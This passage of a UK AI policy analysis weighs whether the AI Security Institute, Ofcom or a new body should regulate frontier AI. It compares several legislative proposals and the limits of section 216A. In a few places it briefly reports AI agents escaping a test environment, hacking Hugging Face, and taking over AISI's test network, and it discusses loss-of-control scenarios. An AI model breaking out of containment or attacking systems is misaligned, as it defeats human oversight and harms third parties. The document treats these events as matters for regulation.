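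If Kestrel encouraged that attachment in adults, neither body could do much about it. AISI could measure the behaviour and raise it with the developer. Ofcom could act if the chatbot was covered by the Act and encouraged suicide or serious self-harm, because encouraging either is a priority offence, but it is legal to make a lonely adult dependent on a product. For children, the government's planned rules on breaks and sexual role-play would give Ofcom more to enforce.

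AISI has done much more of the experimental work on persuasion than Ofcom. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), written by a team that included AISI researchers, tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. It found that extra training for persuasion could make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and that the methods which made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A developer could therefore make Kestrel considerably more persuasive without improving its other abilities, and a general test of its abilities might miss the change.

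Ofcom enforces strict rules on political impartiality in broadcasting, but has no similar rules for chatbots. Foreign interference is a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so services must deal with illegal influence campaigns by foreign states. Ofcom also has an advisory committee on misinformation. Neither the offence nor the committee would let Ofcom stop a Californian company from releasing a chatbot that argued well, and perhaps misleadingly, for one party without breaking the law.

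### Links between Ofcom and AISI

Despite this shared ground, the two bodies do not appear to have a published agreement or staff on secondment to each other. AISI is also not a member of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, where Ofcom works with the data protection, competition and financial regulators.

Narayan said in February that AISI "often speaks to representatives in Ofcom", and that this was meant to help Ofcom use its functions earlier in the development of AI as well as after release. The minister gave no example of the talks having done so. Both bodies also have links with the National Cyber Security Centre. It advised AISI on its cyber ranges, and Digital Watch's *UK Ofcom sets out AI safety and innovation strategy* names it among the bodies working with Ofcom on risks including deepfakes and chatbot safety.

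AISI has made more formal arrangements with institutes abroad. Its memorandum with its Australian counterpart, which the government announced in *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, provides for shared research and possible staff exchanges. Ofcom could presumably make a similar arrangement without any new law.

Ofcom and AISI would find it harder to share what companies tell them. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 prevents Ofcom from disclosing information about a business that it obtained under its powers, unless the business consents or a listed exception applies. One exception allows disclosure that helps Ofcom carry out its own functions, so Ofcom could probably show AISI test results that it needed help to understand. AISI learned about Kestrel's weaknesses because the developer trusted it with them. If AISI passed them to a regulator that can fine the developer,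 the developer might not give AISI access to its next model.

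## Should the AI Security Institute become the regulator or remain a tester?

Someone would need to hold any legal right to test a model like Kestrel before its release, and AISI is the obvious candidate because it already does the testing. People who want a frontier AI law disagree about whether AISI should also be able to punish the developer. In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes turning AISI into a licensing regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) recommends an independent AISI that stays out of regulation. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a new regulator for frontier developers, separate from AISI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, wants an AI Authority to coordinate the existing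 regulators, and *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation* (Holmes, 2026) summarises the case for it.

All of these proposals except Holmes's start from the same promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, set limits beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay within those limits, and have a plan for any model that exceeded them. The proposers disagree more about who should enforce developers' obligations than about what those obligations should be.

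| | AISI as licensing regulator | AISI as technical body | New frontier regulator | AI Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Developers, data centres and makers of applications | Well-resourced developers of highly capable models | Developers of the largest models | Any business that develops, deploys or uses AI |
| Main duties | Obtain a licence and avoid banned capabilities | Manage risks and report on them | Keep risks tolerable, prevent theft of models, be transparent | Appoint an AI officer, disclose training data, label products, accept audits |
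| Who tests | AISI, by implication | Mainly companies and outside assessors, with AISI's methods | Left open, with AISI supplying expertise | Auditors whom the Authority accredits |
| Who decides | A board within the new regulator | Ministers at first, later existing regulators or a new one | The new regulator | Existing regulators |
| Penalty | Shutdown or refusal of a licence, with no fines mentioned | Left open | Enforcement action of an unspecified kind | Left to ministers' regulations |
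| Today's AISI | Becomes the regulator | Gains independence but no power to punish | Stays in government as a source of expertise | Not mentioned |

### Licences from AISI

ControlAI's brief has no date, but it uses AISI's present name and treats Peter Kyle as secretary of state, so it probably comes from 2025. Under the plan, AISI would issue three kinds of licence:

- A training licence, for developers that plan to use more than 10²⁵ operations, or individual calculations, to train a model. They would have to explain how they would reduce the risks and how they would shut down a model that became too dangerous.
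- A compute licence, for cloud companies and data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence, for developers that build on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

These thresholds are low for a law about frontier AI. Ritchie and colleagues note that only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁵ operations when EU legislators proposed the same figure in 2023, and that training runs were growing about fourfold a year. The threshold for data centres is lower still. A centre running at 10¹⁷ operations a second would need about three years to perform 10²⁵ operations. Roughly a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach that speed in theory, and some universities own far more computing power. AISI would therefore have to license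 many organisations that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time.

ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities, even in models below the thresholds. No system would be allowed to surpass human intelligence in general tasks or escape its designated environment, and the regulator could forbid systems to use outside networks even with their owner's permission. Nobody would be allowed to develop a system without a robust argument that its dangerous capabilities were under control. ControlAI also says AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems.

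The last ban would affect work that developers already do, since they use AI to build their next models. As soon as it became the regulator, AISI would have to either stop this work at every leading developer under its jurisdiction or interpret the ban so narrowly that it permitted most of what ControlAI fears.

An AI Security Board, advised by a new scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application. ControlAI placed the regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has since lost its functions, so the regulator would need a new parent department. ControlAI also wrote that the government had already promised to change AISI from an advisory to a statutory body. Ministers had promised the statutory footing, but not the licensing and shutdown powers that make up most of the plan.

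A later draft law, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, gives the enforcement powers to the home secretary and does not name AISI. The home secretary could designate a public authority to enforce the law but would remain responsible for what it did. AISI might still do the testing, because the home secretary could appoint anyone to test a system during an inspection. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill in Parliament as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

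The bill is much harsher than the brief. A person who intentionally or recklessly developed superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The same penalties would apply to anyone who intentionally automated AI research to a substantial extent without human approval at each important stage. If a model's abilities were approaching a level that threatened national security, the home secretary could also issue an emergency direction, lasting up to six months at a time, even to a developer that had broken no rule.

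These offences would apply only to activities that took place in substantial part in the UK, or to people who directed such activities. Kestrel's training in California would normally fall outside them. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be much more exposed to prosecution than its American rivals.

ControlAI may still support AISI as a regulator, since the bill aims to prevent one kind of system, while the brief would license frontier development in general. But ControlAI can no longer be cited simply as a supporter of enforcement by AISI. Others still hold that position. A parliamentarian writes in PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill* that "everyone involved knows what needs to be done", namely to give AISI a statutory footing and regulatory powers. A public petition recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Establish the AI Security Institute as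 a statutory body* (2025) asked for AISI to have the power to block dangerous models and for its teams to work inside the sector regulators.

### An independent AISI without enforcement powers

Many of the people involved did not want AISI to become the regulator. In September 2024, when ministers were still drafting an AI bill, the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, wrote a position paper with academics from Oxford and Cambridge advising that AISI should not police AI companies. Some contributors worked for companies that AISI might test, including Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and policy staff from Microsoft and Meta. According to an editor's note, contributors did not necessarily endorse every point.

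The paper recommends making AISI an arm's-length body that ministers would fund but not run day to day. It would develop testing methods, promote international standards and help outside assessors check developers' work. AISI could still run its own tests where they advanced the science, but it would not have to do every evaluation the law required. Developers would remain responsible for showing that their models were safe, perhaps by paying independent firms to assess them.

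The think tank suggested the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' data in England, as a model. The Guardian is independent by law and produces guidance, while the Information Commissioner's Office holds the enforcement powers. The think tank also cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning. An earlier government had meant to make the centre independent but never did, and the think tank thought this had made it less effective.

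Under the paper's proposal, AISI would "monitor and publicly report compliance but not enforce it". Existing regulators would eventually enforce the duties, possibly alongside a new one. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* presented the strategy as an alternative to creating a new regulator for all of AI. That made the paper sound more firmly opposed to a new regulator than it was, since it accepted that one for frontier safety might eventually be necessary. Until then, ministers could impose penalties based on AISI's evidence, with safeguards against political interference.

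That interim arrangement partly undermines the separation. If a minister can fine a developer because of what AISI found, the developer has reason to be as guarded with AISI as with the minister. The National Data Guardian is not a good precedent, because the Guardian does not test companies' products and hand over the results.

The paper also argues that fines have little effect on these companies and that Britain could not block a model's release worldwide without help from other countries. The alternatives it lists include withholding government contracts and restricting access to British resources such as UK Biobank, a large database for health research. These would give ministers some influence over a company in California without the need to collect a fine there, although a developer that wanted neither contracts nor health data could ignore them.

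Part of the paper's case for moving slowly is out of date. In 2024 it concluded that the cyber, biological and national security risks from frontier models were too limited to justify restrictive regulation yet. Since then, two OpenAI models have taken over AISI's hardened test network. The paper's other argument, that AISI would lose the industry's trust if it became a regulator, does not depend on how dangerous the models are.

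Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, proposed a private member's bill on AISI's status. The bill would have made AISI an independent statutory body that tested advanced systems before and after deployment and advised both the government and Parliament. Tarassenko told the Lords on 4 June that a future government could decide overnight to repurpose AISI or shut it down (Hansard, 2026). His bill was not drawn in the ballot that gives such bills parliamentary time.

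The duty to advise Parliament would have made it harder for a prime minister to keep AISI's warnings private. Tarassenko also wanted AISI to advise on whether Britain should ban AI systems designed by other AI systems, with ministers using Henry VIII powers to act on the advice if necessary. AISI would have no power to punish anyone, but a developer could still lose the British market because of its findings. Baroness Lloyd, who replied for the government, said AISI had tested more than 30 models and promised it funding through the spending review.

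### A new regulator beside AISI

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman wrote their paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Markus Anderljung had also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's 2024 paper, which said that a new regulator might eventually be needed. By July 2025 he and his two colleagues were proposing one. He may not have changed his mind, since contributors to the earlier paper did not have to agree with all of it, but the proposal shows that someone can want enforcement soon and still want AISI kept out of it.

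The law would cover developers that used at least a set amount of computing to train a model. The paper suggests setting this threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times ControlAI's, or at a tenth of the computing used to train the largest model, so that it moves with the frontier.

A moving threshold would keep the number of regulated companies small, but it would also release older models from the rules. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a model at the frontier today would drop out of scope in about 20 months without becoming any safer. Ritchie and colleagues expect the law would also need other criteria, such as a model's number of users and whether it has particularly dangerous capabilities. They also note that some newer models perform better when they do more computing while answering a question, and a threshold based on training does not include that computing.

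Developers covered by the law would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to the regulator, to users and to businesses that build on the models. The proposal is "principles-based", meaning that the law would set the result and leave the method to the company. Kestrel's developer, for instance, would have to prevent theft of the model's weights but could choose its own security system.

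The duty to avoid intolerable risks would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to decide what society should tolerate. The paper does not set a limit or say who should. A regulator would struggle to fine a developer without a written limit, so it would need one from ministers or have to develop its own.

Ritchie and colleagues want a regulator with considerable expertise and enforcement powers, but they do not specify the penalties. They think it may be best to keep AISI as a separate source of expertise in government, like the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives technical advice on cyber defence while other bodies enforce the security rules. They do not explain whether AISI would have a right to test models or would keep asking for access, or how its findings would reach the regulator.

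The Tony Blair Institute's paper also estimated that a new regulator would probably take several years to set up. It would need people who could judge whether a developer's safety argument was sound, and AISI employs many of the people in Britain who can. Hiring them would weaken AISI, but without them the regulator would depend heavily on AISI's opinion, and AISI's advice might in practice amount to a decision.

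### Lord Holmes's AI Authority

Holmes's plan is older than the others and has a different purpose. The first version, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, dates from 22 November 2023, about three weeks after AISI's launch, and does not mention AISI. The proposed AI Authority would make sure existing regulators took account of AI, look for gaps between their responsibilities and monitor risks across the economy.

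The duties would apply to any business that develops, deploys or uses AI, so a hairdresser who used a chatbot to take bookings would need a designated AI officer. Anyone involved in training AI would have to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used. Suppliers would have to label their products, and businesses would have to allow independent audits. The bill treats thorough testing as a principle the Authority should consider, but it does not require tests for dangerous capabilities or give anyone an express power to stop a release.

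Ministers could add offences and fines by regulations. They could also change the Authority's functions or dissolve it, provided both Houses approved. An Act normally makes it hard for ministers to abolish a public body, but this one would make it fairly easy.

The first version of Holmes's bill lapsed at the 2024 election. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) records that the bill was reintroduced in the Lords on 4 March 2025. Private members' bills normally lapse at the end of a session, and in June 2026, soon after a new session opened, Holmes was again asking ministers for a law.

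Holmes has presented the same institution as the answer to different problems. According to Verdict's *A small, perfectly formed UK AI authority*, he promoted it in June 2025 as a way to deal with copyright. The February 2026 summary gives more attention to systemic risks and describes the renaming of the AI Safety Institute as unhelpful.

The same summary cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, described that finding to the Lords as support for a regulator with enforcement powers. If that description is accurate, the finding supports the kind of regulator that ControlAI or Ritchie and colleagues want more than it supports Holmes's Authority, which would mostly coordinate other regulators. The finding also does not show whether people want AISI to be the regulator. Even if Parliament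 created the Authority, it might still have to decide what to do with AISI.

### The case for a tester that can act

ControlAI and its allies start from the fact that only the developer decides what to do after an AISI test. If a serious finding would mean giving up a profitable launch, the company has a strong reason to play it down. Lord Watson, a Labour peer who supports ControlAI's campaign, made this argument in the June debate. He said Anthropic had chosen not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its dangerous capabilities, but a company more interested in profit might have chosen differently.

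This does not mean that AISI needs enforcement powers. The best reason for combining testing and enforcement is speed. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week after AISI finished testing it. In that time, a separate regulator would have had to understand AISI's results, hear OpenAI's objections and make a decision. AISI's staff would already have understood the results. With two bodies, a law would probably need a fixed waiting period before release, or the regulator's decisions would often come too late.

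A single body would also be easier to hold to account. If AISI and a separate regulator both knew that Kestrel could break into hospital networks and neither stopped its launch, each could blame the other. AISI could say it had reported the problem, and the regulator could say the report had not been clear enough to justify action.

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer, disagreed that companies needed the threat of punishment. He cited Anthropic's decision to have AISI evaluate Mythos as proof that safety was in a company's commercial interest. That example is weaker now, because Anthropic withheld a later version from AISI in September after a request from the White House. Young also objected that regulation favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over new competitors. This is a reasonable criticism of ControlAI's compute licence and of Holmes's duties on every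 business, but it applies less to a law that covers only the developers of the largest models.

### What AISI might lose

The main argument for keeping AISI out of enforcement is that developers would be less candid with a regulator. If AISI could fine them, every weakness an engineer mentioned might become evidence against the company. Lawyers would want to approve each disclosure, and AISI might receive only what the law required. It would also work more slowly. Ritchie and colleagues quote Clark as saying that AISI "moves as quickly as a tech startup", which would be difficult if each test could lead to a court case.

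Supporters of a stronger AISI can reply that regulators in other fields get information because companies fear the consequences of withholding it. This works well for documents and test results, which a regulator can describe in a legal demand, but less well for an engineer's private suspicion that a safeguard is fragile, because AISI would not know to ask about it. Partly for this reason, Britain separates accident investigation from regulation in aviation. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes without assigning blame, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates the airlines.

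A law could protect some disclosures without separating the tester from the regulator. ControlAI's draft bill would require the home secretary to create a self-reporting scheme so that fear of prosecution did not deter people from reporting accidents. The scheme would protect only those who had taken prescribed precautions. It might persuade a careful company to report that an AI agent had escaped from a test, but a company that had skipped the precautions would still have a reason not to report it.

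AISI's scientific standing could suffer too. A company would be entitled to challenge a decision that kept its product off the market, and a court would want to know how AISI reached it. Fixed, published tests would be easier to defend, but AISI keeps many details secret and has to replace tests that have become too easy for the models. Under ControlAI's draft bill, inspectors could test a model without the company watching and forbid the company to keep the detailed results. The home secretary would still have to give the grounds for a suspension, so the company might learn that its model had failed but be unable to check whether the test was sound. The draft has no appeal procedure, although a company could presumably ask a court to review the decision.

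As a regulator, AISI would also have to defend its own decisions. If it had licensed Kestrel in March and its researchers found a serious flaw in June, publishing the discovery would raise the question of why AISI had missed it. AISI would be freer to report such flaws if it only tested models and did not approve them.

These problems do not rule out a combined body. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, tests batches of vaccines in its laboratories and can also prosecute companies. But scientists largely agree on what a batch of vaccine should contain and how to measure it, and there is no equivalent standard for frontier models. The case for combining testing and regulation would be stronger if scientists agreed on one.

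A more speculative worry is that becoming a regulator could make it harder for AISI to recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it can assemble the right skills. Researchers may accept a lower salary to study unreleased models and publish their findings, but they might be less willing to spend months preparing evidence for an appeal. Some may also want to work for a developer later, which would be awkward after helping to fine it. But a researcher who had left a company over safety might prefer to work for a body that could stop a dangerous release.

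### A right of access with enforcement elsewhere

A compromise would give AISI a legal right to test models and leave punishment to another body. A developer selling a model above a certain threshold in Britain would have to give it to AISI a set time before release. If the developer refused, AISI would tell the other body, which could impose a fine or delay the launch. AISI would only have to prove in court that it had not received the model, not that the model was dangerous.

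None of the proposals contains exactly this arrangement, though it would fit quite easily into two of them. The Tony Blair Institute's paper would let ministers, regulators and expert bodies set the rules on access, and Ritchie and colleagues already propose a separate regulator, which could punish a refusal to give access. ControlAI's draft bill has useful wording for the right of access, under which inspectors could require access to a system and its tools, permission to operate and test it, and the technical help they needed. The law would also have to give AISI a version with the safeguards switched off and more than the four days it had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

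A legal right of access to models would not give AISI everything it now gets by consent. A developer could hand over its model and answer the questions the law required without volunteering any weaknesses its staff had noticed. How much companies would withhold is an empirical question, but the risk exists even if AISI never has the power to fine them.

Foreign governments could also object. Ritchie and colleagues warned in 2025 that the Trump administration might treat foreign regulation of American models as overreach, and saw this as a further reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator. A legal right of access could provoke the same objection. The Tony Blair Institute's paper suggests that Britain could reduce the friction by accepting safety tests already carried out by certain other countries. Developers would not have to repeat those tests, but AISI would depend on American agencies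 for knowledge it exists to gather itself.

The hardest choice is what AISI should tell the enforcer when a developer cooperates and the results are bad. If it shared everything, developers would soon treat the two as one body, but if it shared nothing, its findings would again have no legal consequence unless the enforcer hired its own testers. AISI could put compulsory tests and voluntary research in separate teams and have only the first report to the enforcer, but a developer might reasonably doubt that colleagues in the same building would keep its secrets from each other.

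A narrower rule might work better. Ministers could set thresholds in advance, such as the ability to take over a well-defended network without human help, and AISI would have to report any model that crossed one. Its other findings would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to share them. Kestrel's developer would then know before testing which results could delay its launch, and could discuss the model's other problems with AISI more freely.

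## The case for Ofcom and the other existing regulators

If AISI tested models and another body enforced the law, that body could be an existing regulator. Britain has regulators for medicines, finance, data protection and communications, and Ofcom can already fine several of the companies that build frontier models. People who argue for relying on existing regulators often conflate two claims. One is that Ofcom and its counterparts should regulate the AI products people use, which is government policy. The other, which hardly anyone has proposed, is that Ofcom should oversee how developers build and release frontier models.

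### Regulation at the point of use

In the Lords debate of 4 June 2026, Baroness Lloyd explained the government's policy by saying that AI was a general-purpose technology and that regulators already understood the risks, consumers and competition in their own sectors (Hansard). Software that reads medical scans and software that decides loans fail in different ways, and the medicines and financial regulators know which failures to look for. Lloyd also argued that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing bodies.

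Under this policy, much existing law applies to AI without mentioning it. DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI*, an account of an event the digital regulators' forum held in Parliament, gives an example from finance. Charlotte Clark, a director at the Financial Conduct Authority, explained that the regulator could oversee AI through rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. If a bank's chatbot misleads customers, the regulator can act as it would if an employee had misled them, without having to define AI or write new rules for each new model.

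Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, would go slightly further. He told the Lords that he wanted a fairly short law requiring existing regulators to apply a common set of principles to AI, and opposed a single AI regulator. He feared that a more ambitious law would take as long as the Online Safety Act, with Parliament "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

The policy works less well when only the developer can fix the problem, as with the start-up that could not retrain Kestrel. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Oli Ritchie compares AI with cars, where drivers must follow rules and manufacturers must fit seat belts. If ministers want models to resist jailbreaks, they can put that duty on a handful of developers or on the thousands of businesses that use the models. Ritchie, who co-wrote the 2025 proposal for a new frontier regulator, thinks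 regulating the developers could reduce the total burden of regulation.

Ministers have not really answered this argument. When Harper asked Baroness Lloyd why the government had dropped its original commitment to legislate, Lloyd repeated that regulators understood their sectors. That is a reason to let the financial regulator supervise a bank's chatbot, but it doesn't justify leaving the developer of the underlying model without duties. In a written answer the previous October, Lloyd had accepted that the most advanced systems posed "distinct opportunities and risks", before saying that existing regulators should cover most AI at the point of use.

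The government has also changed what it wants from these regulators. According to Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, the 2023 white paper envisaged them using their enforcement powers on AI, but the emphasis shifted under Labour's AI Opportunities Action Plan. In January 2026 ministers asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. Point-of-use regulation can include strict enforcement, but ministers have recently put more effort into asking regulators to help companies adopt AI.

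### What Ofcom would bring to the job

Ofcom has several advantages over a new regulator. The High Court has upheld its demands for information against three of the world's largest technology companies. Fees from the companies it regulates, rather than taxes, fund its online safety work. It already deals with Meta, Google and X over their consumer services, so its lawyers know how such companies respond to a regulator.

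Ofcom's independence from ministers could be valuable in a dispute over a frontier model. Ministers want American companies to invest in Britain and to keep sharing their models with AISI, and a minister deciding whether to fine one of those companies would have to weigh those interests. Ofcom's board would be under less pressure to consider them.

Ofcom also has more than 100 technology experts, around 60 of whom work on AI, according to its *Supporting and harnessing AI innovation safely*. In its strategy for AI, Ofcom (2026) describes a laboratory where staff test online safety technology. In one experiment they examined how easily people could remove watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify an image as AI-generated. This expertise is useful for dealing with deepfakes, but the work is quite different from testing whether a model can take over a computer network.

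Parliament has repeatedly added to Ofcom's duties, most recently by choosing it as the likely regulator for chatbots that the Online Safety Act does not cover. Expanding Ofcom should be quicker than setting up a new regulator, which the Tony Blair Institute estimated would take several years, but it would still take time. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, and companies did not have to comply with its illegal content duties until March 2025 because Ofcom first had to consult on codes and guidance.

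### Who wants Ofcom to oversee frontier development?

No prominent person or organisation appears to have argued publicly that Ofcom should become the regulator of frontier developers. ControlAI chose AISI for the role in its first plan and the home secretary in its draft bill. Ritchie and the Ada Lovelace Institute both want a dedicated regulator. In July 2026 the institute proposed that this regulator should be able to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute comes closer, since it would eventually give enforcement to existing regulators, but it also allows for a new one. Harper's common principles would apply within each regulator's own sector and would not put any regulator in charge of developers.

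Ofcom has not asked to enforce a frontier AI law either. Computer Weekly reported that shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, Ofcom told MPs it supported the government's plan to regulate AI without a new law, because this gave regulators flexibility. Ofcom's 2026 strategy describes how it is preparing for powers that ministers may give it over chatbots and data centres. These powers would extend its present role but would not put it in charge of developers' research.

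The case for Ofcom as frontier AI regulator is therefore a reasonable inference from its powers and record. Parliament has already created a body that can demand evidence from a reluctant company, withstand an appeal and collect a large fine. But Ofcom may use its powers only for certain purposes.

### How far section 216A could stretch

The quickest way to give Ofcom some responsibility for frontier models would be for ministers to use section 216A. But the Crime and Policing Act ties that power to illegal AI-generated content and priority offences, which would let in some frontier risks and exclude others:

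| Risk | Could regulations under section 216A cover it? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot teaches a terrorist to make a biological weapon | Yes. The listed terrorism offences include weapons training. |
| A chatbot writes scams or makes child abuse images | Yes. Both involve listed crimes. |
| A chatbot helps a criminal break into a network | Not at present, but ministers could probably add hacking to the list. |
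| An agent breaks into a network without instructions | Probably not, because there may be no offender. |
| A developer uses a dangerous model only inside the company | Almost certainly not. |
| A thief copies the model's weights | No. The power concerns what AI services produce and how people use them. |
| A developer publishes the weights | Only indirectly, through services that people later build with them |

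The power best fits the risk that AI helps people make weapons. It extends to the design of AI services, so ministers could require a developer to assess how readily its chatbot gave instructions for a biological weapon, and to reduce the risk. If ministers also extended the existing duty to assess risks before significant changes, developers could in effect have to carry out safety testing before release.

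Under the list of priority offences, a provider could, oddly, have a clear duty to stop its chatbot from helping to plan one shooting but not another, even if the help was the same. Baroness Kidron told the Lords in March that the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had found eight out of ten chatbots willing to help plan shootings in the United States, including at a school and a synagogue (Parallel Parliament). An attack on a synagogue would normally count as terrorism. A school shooting with no political, religious or ideological motive might not, and the list that Parliament passed in 2023 does not include murder.

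Another problem is that whether content is illegal often depends on what someone intended, and a chatbot's provider may not have known what it would write. Taylor Wessing points out that regulated services do not have to act on chatbot output that does not meet the definition of illegal content. Ministers could probably fix this in the regulations, because section 216A lets them rewrite the Act's provisions on bots and automated tools.

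Ministers could also deal with part of the gap on hacking by making it a priority offence, which the Online Safety Act already lets them do by regulations. JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images* notes a plan to use this power for the creation of intimate images without consent. Adding computer hacking would give Ofcom a reason to consider a result like GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy. But regulations under section 216A must still aim to reduce physical or psychological harm to individuals, and ministers cannot change that definition of harm, so an attack that shut down a hospital would fit much more easily than one that stole a company's research.

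Loss of control is harder to cover, even with a longer list of crimes. Most serious offences require a person with a guilty state of mind. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, they were not carrying out a criminal's instructions. If nobody intended or knowingly risked the attack, there may have been no offence for the AI service to facilitate. A law against listed crimes therefore works better when a person misuses a model than when a model behaves in a way that nobody wanted.

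A model that a developer uses only internally is even harder to bring under the Act. Regulations can cover a foreign service only if it has links with the UK, and a system that only engineers in California can use would have no British users. Google DeepMind could not make that argument because it is based in London. But even if ministers removed the Act's exemption for internal business tools, they could regulate DeepMind's internal models only in connection with illegal content and priority offences.

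It is less clear whether ministers could use section 216A to make a developer wait for Ofcom's approval before releasing a chatbot. The section lets them amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act for the permitted purposes. But when the government asked for the power, it told Parliament that it was "appropriately constrained and predictable" and would not mean a major departure from the Act's existing approach. When the scope of a power to amend Acts is in doubt, British courts tend to read it narrowly. A developer facing a licensing scheme made under section 216A would therefore have a good argument that Parliament had never agreed to one.

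### What Parliament would have to amend

To make Ofcom a real frontier regulator, Parliament would have to change at least five things:

- **Purposes:** Ofcom would have to be able to act on severe risks from a model's capabilities, whether or not anyone used the model for a listed crime.
- **Who has duties:** The *Online Safety Act 2023* regulates providers of internet services. A frontier AI law would put duties on developers, starting before they offered a service to anyone.
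- **Harm:** The definition would need to include major damage to infrastructure and the economy.
- **Information:** Ofcom would need a new function that let it demand evidence about unreleased models.
- **Remedies:** Ofcom would need a power to delay a release, and perhaps to restrict what a developer did with a model internally.

After these changes, the law would share little with the Online Safety Act except its enforcement procedure. Parliament could copy that procedure, including the information notices, provisional decisions, appeals and fines, and companies' lawyers would already know how it worked. But the hardest parts of a frontier AI law are deciding which risks are intolerable and what evidence shows that a model is safe enough. The Online Safety Act offers little help with either, so choosing Ofcom would save Parliament less work than it might seem.

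### Objections to using the Online Safety Act

Lauro Fava, a technology lawyer, thinks the Online Safety Act is already too prescriptive and doubts that ministers can simply add chatbots to rules written for social media and search. The government estimates that the Act covers at least 100,000 services, and critics still call it inadequate despite its complexity. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, Fava argues for laws that set objectives and let companies choose how to meet them, because Parliament can pass such laws faster and new technology is less likely to make them outdated.

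The government replies that section 216A lets ministers write separate duties for chatbots. This deals with the poor fit but adds to the complexity. However, Fava's objection is stronger against amending the Act than against choosing Ofcom. Parliament could pass a short, principles-based law on frontier AI, of the kind Ritchie and colleagues propose, and still name Ofcom as its enforcer.

Others object that section 216A covers too little. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University who advises the Online Safety Act Network, said the power had to concern illegality because it was part of a crime bill (Yan, 2026, *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*). Chatbots also cause problems with mental health and addiction, she said, so "you end up with a partial solution". Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* makes a similar criticism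 but notes that the separate power over children's access may fill some of the gap. Neither source discusses frontier development, where the restriction to illegality leaves out even more.

Even the coverage of ordinary chatbots is uncertain. Kidron said officials had told her they planned to narrow the scope when writing the regulations and could not guarantee that the final measures would cover generative AI or search. She also objected to giving one minister so much power to change an Act that had taken years of debate. Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, told Yan that this would set "a worrying precedent for trust".

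That criticism weakens the argument from Ofcom's independence. Ofcom decides its own cases, but under section 216A a minister would decide which AI services it regulated and what duties those services had. A future minister who wanted to please an American developer could exempt its services without interfering in any investigation. However, both Houses would have to approve the regulations, and Elena Martellozzo, a criminologist at Middlesex University, pointed out to Yan that the powers are tied to specific harms. A frontier AI law could protect Ofcom better by putting the main duties in the Act itself.

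### Would Ofcom neglect rare catastrophes?

Most of Ofcom's online safety work concerns harms that are already happening. It hears from victims, charities and MPs about deepfakes, fraud and material that encourages suicide. It would get no such complaints about a pandemic that an AI model might one day help cause. If staff and money were short, Ofcom would find it hard to justify moving investigators from child abuse images to a model that might never hurt anyone. Its work on frontier models could slowly shrink without anyone deciding to cut it.

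Ofcom's general approach to regulation adds to this worry. Its AI strategy describes "a bias against intervention", combined with a willingness to intervene promptly when necessary, and says Ofcom will act where AI-enabled harms arise. This is sensible for a new feature on a social network, which Ofcom can order the company to change after the first complaints, but it is a poor approach to a model that could help someone start an epidemic, because the first harm to arise might be the epidemic itself.

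Besides regulating content, Ofcom has duties on the security of telecoms networks, where serious failures are rare and prevention matters more than complaints. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Ofcom worked with AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief the companies it regulates. In a letter, it told operators of essential services to assess the security risks from frontier models and take appropriate action. This shows that Ofcom can take an interest in dangerous capabilities, but it was asking companies to defend themselves against frontier models and had no comparable instruction to give the developers.

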